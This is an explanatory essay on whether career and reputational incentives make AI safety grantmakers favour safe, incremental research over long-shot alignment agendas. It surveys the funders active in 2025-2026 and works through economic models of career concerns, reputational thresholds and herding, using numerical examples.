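# Do reputational incentives push AI safety funders toward safe, incremental research?

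## Who funds AI safety research and who judges the funders

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical core is alignment research, the search for ways to make an AI system pursue its developers' intended aims, even when the system is more capable than the people supervising it. AI companies employ many researchers. Others work in universities, in nonprofit laboratories or on their own, and most of these depend on grants from philanthropists and governments.

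Grantmakers seldom give away their own money. They keep their role only while someone else trusts their judgement, and one worry in the field is that this makes them cautious. A grantmaker who wants to stay trusted might prefer a project that will probably produce a decent paper to alignment work that will probably fail but would matter enormously if it worked. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Braun wrote that job and funding incentives "are biased against research ambition". Braun conceded in the same thread to knowing little about current grantmaking, so the remark shows little more than that some people suspect such a bias.

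### From donor to researcher

Money for AI safety can pass through several organizations before it reaches a researcher, so the original donors may never have heard of the people they fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna started a foundation, Good Ventures, which gives most of its AI money through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Open Philanthropy gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to distribute as grants. According to its page *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. One grantee, Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley, studies how to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go.

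The donor is the person or body that provides the money and can withdraw it. The funder is the institution that makes the grant, and the grantmaker is the individual who evaluates proposals and recommends or decides which ones to fund. The overseer decides whether the grantmaker keeps that role, and may be the donor, a manager, a board or a minister. The overseer controls the grantmaker's discretion, meaning the money and freedom of choice the grantmaker will have in future.

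A donor who relies on a grantmaker faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the donor, hands a decision to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different, and then has to work out whether the agent is deciding well. An investor can at least look at the returns. A donor to alignment research has little to look at, because the results have to hold for AI systems that do not exist yet, and judging whether a paper brings such results closer requires specialist knowledge that takes years to acquire. Donors therefore turn to the easier question of whether the grantmaker is any good.

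Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and has built software for allocating grants, described the donor's position in a conversation with Austin Chen, the founder of the grant platform Manifund. Rich people, Habryka said, must hand their wealth to someone who will spend it on projects whose metrics are "much less legible than market feedback", meaning harder for a non-specialist to assess. Most hire someone they already know well, and trust becomes the scarce resource. Habryka contrasted this with GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published the reasoning behind each recommendation so that donors could check it, and Habryka thinks this openness helped persuade Moskovitz to entrust Karnofsky with far larger sums. Habryka was planning a rival funding system at the time, which gave him a reason to criticize the existing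 ones. Still, personal acquaintance and open reasoning can both earn a donor's trust before any grant has succeeded or failed.

### The funders in late 2026

The figures below come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled that summer. Many are best guesses, and some money appears in two rows because one funder gave it to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
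| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | no estimate |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | closing |

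Coefficient's own count for 2025 is a little lower, at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. These commitments cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and Coefficient expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, expected a newly hired grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. This gives individual grantmakers a great deal of discretion, and some of them were hired straight from university.

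The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses the S-process, in which several evaluators, called recommenders, rank applicants and the donor chooses whose rankings to follow. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and was due to distribute $34.92 million, according to *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SFF plans to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, but $6 million to $12 million of that is for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so the bulletin's $30 million probably overstates what AI safety will get. Habryka's new system, Lightcone Commons, also uses the S-process, with a round planned about every three months.

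Among the smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants after 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Coefficient committed ten times the LTFF's lifetime total that August alone. The same month, the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing it. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million and grants typically below $150,000. Manifund, a public platform built partly on regranting, made 234 grants in 2025. Regranting gives individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement, without committee approval.

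Governments contribute less, and the British government is the most visible of them. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners run the Alignment Project, which gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a separate programme, Safeguarded AI. It supports specialists in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and in formal verification, which uses proof to check that a system meets its specification, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

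A much larger sum may come from shareholders in AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the shares in the company's new Public Benefit Fund at about $74 billion four days later. Employees have pledged stock worth around $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion in shares at a price of $95 each. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company's share prospectus describes those promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on recipients. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

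Muehlhauser wrote in May that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Many of them will be choosing a grantmaker for the first time. Nobody knows how much of the money will reach AI safety research.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the bulletin's total for 2025 and about 56% of its projected total for 2026. Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together make up roughly 90% of the 2026 figure. The totals leave out government funding and the companies' own research, and the OpenAI Foundation's estimate covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models.

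Counting funders also exaggerates the number of independent donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn both contribute to Lightcone Commons, and FAR.AI's grant programme runs on Coefficient's money. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away across all causes came from one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient's dependence on the couple is easing. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than double the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. For now, a grantmaker who loses the confidence of two or three donors has few other sources of money.

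### Incremental research and long-shot agendas

Incremental research is work likely to produce a modest, recognisable result within the grant period. For example, a team might spend a year measuring how often an automated monitor that reads an AI model's written reasoning fails to detect misbehaviour. It would end with an error rate and probably a paper that other researchers can use.

A long-shot agenda is a research programme with a low chance of success and a very large value if it succeeds. An example would be the search for a mathematical proof that some training method yields an honest system however capable that system becomes. Years of effort might produce nothing that an outsider would recognise as progress. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a search for technical work of roughly this kind, ambitious enough that it "might apply even to strongly superintelligent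 systems". Calling research long-shot or incremental is not a judgement of its quality. Braun complains about a lack of ambition but still sees high value in narrowly scoped projects, especially for new researchers.

A grant can have a low chance of success without being far from the mainstream or risking public embarrassment, though people who discuss risk-taking by funders often treat the three as the same thing. Coefficient recently gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The institute may well contribute nothing to alignment, but few donors would think less of a grantmaker for backing a Fields medallist.

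Distance from the mainstream means how odd a cause looks to other people. When asked about causes such as shrimp welfare, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "being weird is a cost". A shrimp welfare project can look very odd and still have a good chance of succeeding. Berger also recalled that AI safety seemed weird ten years ago, when the case for it rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome". AI safety has since become respectable, but that doesn't make any particular proof more likely to succeed.

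Bad press and legal trouble can embarrass funders. Habryka told Chen that the SFF had stopped making speculation grants, its fast payments between rounds, to advocacy organisations, and guessed that this had delayed between $3 million and $10 million of funding. The LTFF's outgoing lead described similar pressure in *Closing the LTFF*. Many of the grants the fund's managers found most exciting created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the fund, and some also created reputational risk. Over time the lead began "shaping what I was willing to consider" around the charity's constraints. The difficult cases were grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy.

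Both accounts are good evidence that worry about an institution's reputation changes which grants it makes, and Good Ventures has had such worries too. The accounts provide little evidence about technical research, where a failed attempt to prove an alignment theorem does not lead to embarrassing press coverage.

### Four conditions

The claim that reputation pushes grantmakers away from long-shot agendas holds only if all of the following are true:

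1. A grantmaker's future discretion depends on how good the overseer thinks the grantmaker's judgement is.
2. The overseer forms that opinion from the visible outcomes of individual grants.
3. Long shots look worse than incremental research by that measure.
4. The effect is strong enough to change which grants the grantmaker makes.

The link between discretion and perceived judgement is the easiest to document. The LTFF's managers closed the fund rather than pass on its name because they believed donors had trusted them in particular. The outgoing lead wrote that the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and that a new team should build its own record and be judged on that. But a shortage of grantmakers weakens the link. According to lukeprog, Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it plans to in its hiring rounds. An overseer who cannot replace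 a grantmaker has reason to tolerate some failures.

It is less clear that overseers judge by the outcomes of individual grants. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, has arranged to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund should have a track record to examine (Giving What We Can, *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). A few months is too short for most research to succeed or fail, so an evaluation that early will have to rely on the fund's choices and reasons. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports explaining what the fund supported and why, and has warned donors to expect little or nothing from most grants and an occasional large success. Donors who take that warning seriously will judge the whole portfolio. But outcomes still come up, as when Berger defended Coefficient's early AI safety grants by telling Smith that they had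 "aged really well".

If overseers counted successes, grantmakers would have a reason to avoid long shots even when those were the better grants. Suppose an incremental project has an 80% chance of a result worth 10 units, and a long shot has a 2% chance of a result worth 1,000. The expected values are 8 and 20, so the long shot is the better grant. But a grantmaker who makes ten incremental grants can expect about eight successes, while one who backs ten independent long shots has about an 82% chance of having none (0.98^10). An overseer who knew the odds could allow for this, but a donor without specialist knowledge who sees ten failures cannot tell whether each project had a 2% chance of success or no chance.

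The hardest part to establish is whether any of this changes actual grants, because a portfolio full of incremental research has other possible explanations. Grantmakers may think the available long shots are bad bets, or they may receive too few proposals for them. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient has received no good applications for many of the gaps it wants to fill, and that it has begun recruiting founders for them itself. Coefficient has also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research, so concern for reputation does not rule out large bets on alignment. Ideally, one would isolate the effect of reputation by comparing how the same grantmaker chooses among the same proposals under two overseers who reward different things.

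## Why a grantmaker judged by results may choose the safer grant

Economists call the wish to look skilled in the future a career concern, and have built models of how it changes people's choices at work. Most of these models build on Bengt Holmström's paper "Managerial Incentive Problems", first published in 1982 and republished in a journal in 1999. Holmström wrote about company managers, but a grantmaker is in a similar position.

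### Holmström's model

In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama suggested that companies might not need bonuses to make managers work hard, because a manager who performs badly will get worse job offers later. Holmström tested that idea in a formal model.

At the start of the model nobody knows how able a manager is, and that includes the manager. Everyone shares the same rough estimate. The manager does some work and everyone sees the result, which is the sum of the manager's ability, effort and luck. Employers cannot see these ingredients separately. They compare the result with what they expected, and revise their estimate of the manager's ability using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence:

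new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − expected result)

The weight k is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and luck, so it lies between 0 and 1. If ability and luck vary equally, k is one half, and a result 4 units better than expected raises the estimate of ability by 2. If luck varies far more than ability, the same result barely changes the estimate. Employers then compete for the manager, so the next wage adjusts to match the new estimate.

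No contract in the model rewards good results, but the manager still has a reason to work hard because good results raise future wages. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it when judging ability, so a manager who stopped making it would look less able. The incentive weakens as employers become more certain of the manager's ability, because k shrinks. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in this part of the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

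A grantmaker's future reward is discretion as well as a wage. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that career incentives can be strong enough to make financial incentives unnecessary. They can also be unbalanced, because some signs of performance are more visible than others.

### From effort to the choice of project

Holmström's paper also contained an example in which reputation leads a manager to turn down good investments. The economist Ying Chen explained the reasoning in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* (2015). A manager can stay in an established market with a known return or enter a new one, where success depends partly on skill. Neither the manager nor the employer knows how skilled the manager is. Staying reveals nothing about skill, while entering the new market will make the manager look better or worse.

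The manager can see how promising the new market is, but the employer can't. If the manager enters, the employer infers that the market is fairly promising. That is true on average, but it leads the employer to overestimate the chance of success in a market that is only just worth entering. The manager should therefore expect to lose some reputation by entering such a market, and may stay out even though the company would gain.

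Holmström and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, turned this example into a full model and asked what a company could do about it. Their manager dislikes the risk that each investment poses to the manager's own market value. The best contract insures against that risk by letting the wage rise when the manager's reputation improves but not fall when it gets worse. The manager then has something to gain from investing and little to lose, and wants to invest too much, so the company has to ration capital. In the 1984 working paper behind the article, the best investment rule accepted fewer projects than the cost of capital alone would justify. A funder that promised never to hold a failed grant against anyone might have the same problem, and want to cap each grantmaker's budget.

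Caution can also benefit the people whose money is at stake. In *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992) found that managers who are building a reputation favour relatively safe projects, which suits the company's bondholders. Shareholders may benefit too, because a company with cautious managers can borrow more. Donors to AI safety have no bondholders to reassure, so they benefit less from a grantmaker's caution.

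### A worked example

Suppose a grantmaker has money for one grant. The grantmaker and their overseer both think there is a 50% chance that the grantmaker is skilled, meaning good at picking and supporting projects that succeed. The numbers here are invented.

A safe grant has a 90% chance of success if the grantmaker is skilled and a 70% chance if not, and success is worth 1 unit. A long shot has a 10% chance if the grantmaker is skilled and a 2% chance if not, and success is worth 20 units. If the two levels of skill are equally likely, the safe grant has an 80% chance of success and an expected value of 0.8 units. The long shot has a 6% chance and an expected value of 1.2 units, so a donor who wants the largest expected benefit should prefer it.

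The overseer sees which grant the grantmaker made and whether it succeeded, and updates by Bayes' rule. After a successful safe grant, the probability that the grantmaker is skilled is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

The same calculation gives the other three beliefs.

| Result | Chance of this result | Belief that the grantmaker is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Safe grant succeeds | 80% | 0.56 |
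| Safe grant fails | 20% | 0.25 |
| Long shot succeeds | 6% | 0.83 |
| Long shot fails | 94% | 0.48 |

This overseer is fair about failed long shots. Even a skilled grantmaker's long shots fail nine times in ten, so a failure lowers the overseer's belief that the grantmaker is skilled only from 0.50 to 0.48. A failed safe grant would instead halve the initial 0.50.

But suppose the grantmaker keeps discretion only if the belief ends at 0.5 or higher. The safe grant preserves discretion 80% of the time, and the long shot 6% of the time. A grantmaker who cares only about the good the grant does will still choose the long shot, but in this example a moderate concern for keeping discretion is enough to reverse the choice. The long shot does 0.4 units more good on average but is 74 percentage points less likely to preserve discretion, so the grantmaker will switch to the safe grant once keeping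 discretion is worth more than about 0.54 units (0.4 / 0.74), or roughly half of one successful safe grant.

A bar of exactly 0.5 makes sense if the overseer can hire a replacement at no cost and a typical replacement also has a 50% chance of being skilled. The overseer then has reason to replace anyone whose chance of being skilled falls even slightly below 0.5.

### Moving the bar

The prediction changes completely if the bar moves a little in either direction.

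| Belief needed to keep discretion | Kept after a safe grant | Kept after a long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 6% |

If the bar is 0.45, only the safe grant puts the grantmaker's career at risk, because the belief stays at 0.48 even if the long shot fails. If the bar is 0.6, only a successful long shot clears it. Reputation favours the safe grant only when the bar is between about 0.48 and 0.56.

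How hard it is to replace people therefore matters a lot. A grantmaker has no reason for caution if their overseer would accept a fall of just over two percentage points rather than start a search. Coefficient's trouble in filling its grantmaking posts suggests that it would keep staff who are worse than a typical recruit, which would make long shots safer for them than the first calculation implies. A donor who can easily move money to another fund may set a higher bar.

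This tolerance can run out, though. A second failed long shot lowers the belief to 0.46, and a third lowers it to 0.44, below the bar of 0.45. Three long-shot grants in a row have about an 84% chance of all failing. Overseers can partly avoid this problem by judging many grants together against the number of successes they should expect.

The grantmaker's starting reputation matters in the same way. If the bar stays at 0.5 and the initial belief varies, only grantmakers who start between about 0.44 and 0.52 have a better chance of keeping discretion with the safe grant. Someone who starts at 0.6 would fall only to 0.58 after a failed long shot, still above the bar, but to 0.33 after a failed safe grant. Someone who starts at 0.4 would reach only 0.46 with a successful safe grant, still below the bar, but 0.77 with a successful long shot. Grantmakers who start at 0.75 or above keep their discretion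 even if the grant fails, whichever type they choose.

*When Promotions Induce Good Managers to Be Lazy* (Loss and Renucci, 2004) models managers who win promotion if their reputation clears a bar. A manager already above the bar wants employers to learn as little as possible, and so picks the project whose result depends more on luck. That manager also works less hard, because effort does less for a manager's reputation when luck mostly determines the result. A manager below the bar needs employers to change their minds, and so picks the more informative project if the promotion is attractive enough. These choices depend on employers seeing how risky each project is. If they can't, the model gives the usual prediction that managers above the bar play safe and those below it gamble.

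Some models predict that caution increases with reputation. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) describes senior analysts and established doctors who seem more conservative than their juniors. In its model, experts with better reputations have their risky advice followed more often, so they have more chances to fail in public. The model also assumes that, for a respected expert, failure is at least as informative as success. That assumption fits a project that everyone expects to work, such as a famous surgeon's routine operation, but it fits long-shot research badly. In the worked example, failure lowers the overseer's belief by 2 points and success raises it by 33.

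### An overseer who cannot tell the grants apart

So far the overseer could tell a long shot from a safe grant, which many donors would struggle to do. Suppose the bar is again 0.45, where the long shot seemed to pose no risk to the grantmaker's position, but the overseer mistakes a failed long shot for a failed safe grant. The overseer's belief then drops to 0.25 instead of 0.48, and the grantmaker loses discretion. The long shot now protects the grantmaker's position only when it succeeds, which is 6% of the time, compared with 80% for the safe grant. The grantmaker again has reason to choose the safe grant, even though the overseer's bar hasn't changed.

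A failure can push the belief below the bar even if the overseer reasons correctly. Suppose the overseer knows that half of all grants are long shots, but not which half. After any failure, their belief would be about 0.44, just under the bar. A grantmaker could survive a failure only if at least 60% of grants were long shots.

The same overseer and the same bar can therefore support two different habits. If nearly every grantmaker funds long shots, a failure looks normal and nobody loses discretion over it, so grantmakers can choose whichever grant does more good. But if nearly everyone makes safe grants, a failure looks like incompetence, and anyone who tries a long shot will probably lose their position. Neither group has a reason to change, so a field could stay cautious even if every donor in it wanted more ambitious research.

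A grantmaker can reduce this problem by saying in advance that a project will probably fail, if the overseer can check the claim. Ying Chen found that when a project's quality is verifiable and the agent doesn't know their own ability, the agent reveals the quality and makes the right choice. Grantmakers can try to make quality verifiable by publishing their reasoning, as GiveWell did for its donors. This should work less well for alignment theory, where a donor may be unable to tell a good argument for a long shot from an excuse prepared in advance.

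### Why a low chance of success is not enough

People sometimes explain the bias by saying that long shots usually fail and failure hurts a reputation. That can't be the whole explanation. In the worked example, the average belief after a safe grant is

0.80 × 0.5625 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.50

and the average belief after a long shot is

0.06 × 0.833 + 0.94 × 0.479 = 0.50

Both averages equal the belief the overseer started with. This must be true whenever the overseer knows the odds and updates correctly. If the overseer could predict a lower average, they would already have lowered their belief. On average, the long shot's frequent small losses of reputation exactly offset its rare large gain.

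A grantmaker whose reward rises in a straight line with the overseer's belief that they are skilled therefore expects the same reward from either grant. For example, if a donor sets next year's budget at $10 million times the probability that the grantmaker is skilled, and currently puts that probability at 50%, the expected budget is $5 million whichever grant the grantmaker chooses. A bias toward one grant appears only if the reward jumps at a threshold or follows a curve instead of a straight line.

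*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) models how reputation affects risk-taking when the safe option reveals nothing about ability. Reputation discourages risk if each gain in reputation is worth less than the one before, and encourages it if each gain is worth more. If every gain is worth the same, reputation has no effect.

In the worked example, the safe grant reveals something about ability. It moves the overseer's belief by 0.10 on average, while the long shot moves it by 0.04. Someone who dislikes uncertainty about their reputation might therefore prefer the long shot, because its usual result reveals so little about them. If the reward is the square root of the belief, which gives diminishing returns, its average is 0.700 after the safe grant and 0.705 after the long shot. If the reward is the square of the belief, the averages are 0.266 and 0.257, so the safe grant is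 better. Both results are the opposite of what Lukyanov's rule would suggest. If the safe grant instead succeeded 80% of the time for everyone, the results would fit the rule. So a general dislike of reputational risk does not by itself make a grantmaker avoid long shots. The strong bias in the example comes from the threshold and from the grantmaker starting so close to it.

Lukyanov's conclusion also holds only if successes and failures are equally likely to stay on the record. In that model, a result that disappears does nothing for a researcher's career, so an unpublished failure is worse than a published one. Some journals now accept studies for publication before anyone knows the results, a format called Registered Reports, and Lukyanov predicts that this will encourage researchers with strong reputations to take more risks. A grantmaker whose failed risky grants produce readable reports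 may benefit similarly, because donors can at least see that the attempts were competent.

A straight-line reward can still produce some caution when the grantmaker knows more about a project than the overseer does. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) studies an adviser who can recommend a risky project or keep quiet about it. A failed project goes on the adviser's record, but nobody sees the loss when the adviser keeps quiet about a good one. The adviser recommends only projects that seem promising enough, and the market judges all of them by their average quality. That standard is too high for the weakest project worth recommending, as in Holmström's example. The adviser therefore sets a higher bar than is best for the organization, despite being indifferent to risk and sharing the organization's view of which projects are good.

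To see how large this effect might be, suppose the worked example has two equally common kinds of long shot. On average, grantmakers succeed with 7.5% of the better kind and 4.5% of the weaker kind, and skill multiplies the chance of success by five in both cases. The weaker kind has an expected value of 0.9, still above the safe grant's 0.8. The overseer can't tell the two kinds apart, assumes that the grantmaker funds both, and judges each by the 6% average. A grantmaker who backs the weaker kind can then expect the overseer's belief that they are skilled to be 0.495 rather than 0.5, which is a tiny penalty. If the grantmaker's reward rises in a straight line with that belief, the penalty would outweigh the extra 0.1 units of value only if being seen as certainly skilled rather than certainly unskilled were worth about 19 units to them. With the bar of 0.5, by contrast, the choice reversed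 when discretion was worth 0.54.

### When reputation encourages too much risk

Reputation can also push a grantmaker toward long shots that a donor should reject. If a successful long shot were worth 5 units instead of 20, its expected value would fall to 0.3, below the safe grant's 0.8.

A grantmaker with a weak reputation may fund the bad long shot anyway. With a starting belief of 0.4 and a bar of 0.5, the long shot offers a 5% chance of keeping discretion and the safe grant offers none. The grantmaker will prefer the long shot if they value that discretion at more than 10 units. Grantmakers who are comfortably above the bar may instead choose the long shot to avoid revealing anything. With a starting belief of 0.5 and a bar of 0.45, they will prefer it once discretion is worth more than 2.5 units.

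Large rewards for stars have a similar effect. Suppose a grantmaker needs a reputation of 0.5 to keep the existing budget, and one whose reputation passes 0.8 also attracts large new donations. Only a successful long shot can raise a grantmaker's reputation from 0.5 to 0.83. A grantmaker who cared only about their own career would choose the long shot if the extra reward were worth more than about 12 times as much as keeping the existing budget. That is a high threshold, but the sums now heading for AI safety are large compared with what most grantmakers control. A person known for spotting one great research agenda early might go from managing $5 million a year to managing $100 million.

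The prediction can also reverse if grantmakers know how skilled they are. Ying Chen showed that an agent with this knowledge always takes too much risk, whatever the shape of the reward. Skilled agents are more likely to succeed with the risky project, so choosing it signals confidence in one's own skill. In Chen's model, even an agent who takes the risk and fails ends up with a better reputation than one who played safe. Unskilled agents therefore take the risk too, because choosing the safe project would reveal their lack of skill.

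Chen's safe project doesn't test skill because its return is known, but safe grants in the worked example do. A grantmaker who privately knows they are skilled can expect the overseer's belief that they are skilled to be 0.53 on average after the safe grant and 0.51 after the long shot. One who knows they are unskilled can expect 0.47 and 0.49. The skilled grantmaker therefore prefers the safe grant, which is a chance to demonstrate reliability, while the unskilled one prefers the long shot because it reveals less about their skill. An overseer who noticed this pattern would think less of anyone who funded long shots, which would push all grantmakers back toward safe grants.

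Moselle and Zeckhauser reached a similar conclusion. In their model, good agents choose low risk and bad agents choose high risk, provided the market has no strong opinion of them beforehand. Data on 2,462 firms over 24 years fitted the prediction, since the better firms had steadier performance. This is fairly weak evidence about reputation, because well-run firms might have steadier results even if nobody were watching. In the model in *The Hidden Perils of Career Concerns in R&D Organizations*, highly capable people choose moderately difficult tasks to show what they can do, while less capable people choose extremely difficult ones, where failure proves little about their ability. A donor who rewarded anyone with a portfolio full of long shots might therefore attract less capable people.

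Which version applies probably depends on the grantmaker's experience. Someone Coefficient hired straight from university knows little more than their manager about whether they will be good at the job, as Holmström assumes. After several years of talking to grantees and watching projects develop, they are likely to know much more about this than a distant donor does. Chen makes the same point about experience in general. The argument that grantmakers will be too cautious is therefore strongest for new ones, particularly those an overseer could easily replace.

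These models all concern the decision to start a project, but a concern for reputation can have a different effect once the project is under way. Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, studied managers who learn privately that a project is going badly and delay quitting because quitting would reveal the failure. Their example is a bank that keeps rolling over bad loans. A grantmaker might similarly renew funding for an alignment agenda after losing faith in it, leaving less money for new ones.

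## Why grantmakers may copy one another, and what fund managers show

By the time a funder considers a proposal, another funder may already have approved or rejected it, and an overseer can compare the two decisions. This gives the second funder a reason to agree with the first, even when they privately think the first is wrong.

### Agreement as a sign of skill

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who protect their reputations by ignoring their own information and copying other managers' investments, which economists call reputational herding. The model assumes that skilled managers respond to the same real evidence, so they tend to be right or wrong together, while unskilled managers each respond to different noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of skill. If two managers back a project that fails, their employers can partly blame evidence that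 would have misled any skilled person.

Suppose two grantmakers, Ana and Ben, work for different funders and consider the same proposal, which has an even chance of succeeding. Each has a 50% chance of being skilled, and neither knows whether they are. A skilled grantmaker's impression of a proposal is right 80% of the time, and two skilled grantmakers always form the same impression. An unskilled grantmaker's impression is a coin toss. Ana goes first, likes the proposal and funds it. Ben then forms a bad impression of it.

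If the overseer expects Ben to act on his impression, Bayes' rule gives these beliefs that Ben is skilled:

| Ben's decision | Project succeeds | Project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Funds it, like Ana | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Rejects it | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The two impressions cancel out, so Ben still thinks the project has a 50% chance. His expected reputation is 0.56 if he funds it and 0.33 if he rejects it. Being wrong lowers his reputation by 0.04 if Ana is wrong too, but by 0.37 if he is wrong alone. Even being right alone raises it by only 0.03, because their disagreement means that at least one of them is unskilled, and that could be Ben.

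An overseer who works this out will stop expecting honesty from Ben. If Ben would fund the project whatever he thought of it, the overseer learns nothing from his decision, and Ben's reputation stays at 0.50. That is still better than the 0.33 he would get for rejecting the project, so he keeps copying as long as the overseer would take the rejection as sincere.

When Ben copies Ana, he ignores his own impression of the project. Suppose the project is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 60%. Ana's good impression raised the estimated chance to 65%, so her grant was sensible. Ben's bad impression brings the estimate back to 50%, so he should say no. He funds it anyway, and a third funder who sees two approvals may not realise that both rest on Ana's opinion alone.

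Ben has the same reason to copy Ana if she rejects a proposal that he likes. An overseer who expected honesty would put his reputation at 0.60 if he joined the rejection. The incentive to copy is slightly stronger in this case, because a project that nobody funds may never happen, and then no later success could embarrass him.

### Herding without shared mistakes

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that herding usually doesn't depend on skilled people making the same mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. People who want to look like good forecasters side with whichever outcome seems more likely, and they judge that partly from other people's decisions.

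Suppose skilled grantmakers' errors are independent, and the proposal starts with a 55% chance of success instead of 50%. Ana's good impression and Ben's bad one cancel out, leaving the chance at 55%. Ben's expected reputation is 0.47 if he funds the project and 0.43 if he rejects it, so he funds it. In this symmetrical example, herding requires shared mistakes only when the starting odds are exactly even.

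The same reasoning can discourage grantmakers from funding long shots even when they have no colleague to copy. With these numbers, a grantmaker who goes first will follow their own impression only if the proposal's chance of success starts between 35% and 65%. If a proposal starts at 2%, Ana's good impression raises its chance to 3.7%, which could make it an excellent grant, provided success would be valuable enough. But if the overseer expects her to be honest, she can expect a reputation of 0.30 for funding it and 0.60 for rejecting it. Skilled people seldom see promise in a kind of project that nearly always fails, so funding one makes her look less skilled.

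That result depends on how choosy unskilled grantmakers are. In the example, they like half of all proposals, so a grantmaker who likes a long shot is probably unskilled. If they liked long shots as rarely as skilled grantmakers do, about 21% of the time, Ana could fund this one and expect her reputation to stay at 0.50. A donor who believes bad grantmakers like every grand idea will therefore make good grantmakers more cautious than a donor who thinks bad grantmakers choose at random.

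### Copying because others may know more

Grantmakers can also copy one another for reasons unrelated to reputation, because if several competent people have funded a project, they may know something good about it. The economist Abhijit Banerjee modelled this kind of copying in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch did so separately the same year. Their 1998 paper, *Learning from the behavior of others*, uses such "informational cascades" to explain why large groups converge on the same behaviour and are prone to error.

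Suppose grantmakers consider the same proposal one after another. Each wants only to fund good projects, and each forms an independent impression that is right 65% of the time. They can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. If the first two like the project and fund it, a third who dislikes it has two good impressions to weigh against one bad one, and sensibly funds it too. Because the third would have funded it either way, the fourth learns nothing from that decision, and is in the same position as the third. The fourth and everyone after therefore fund the project whatever their own impressions, and their approvals add no information to the first two. If the project is bad, there is still a 12% chance (0.35²) that the first two will like it and start this cascade.

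A cascade and a reputational herd look alike from outside, but they call for different remedies. Grantmakers in a cascade all want the right answer, so they could fix the problem by sharing their notes. Sharing notes would work less well in a reputational herd, because Ben would have a reason to leave his doubts out.

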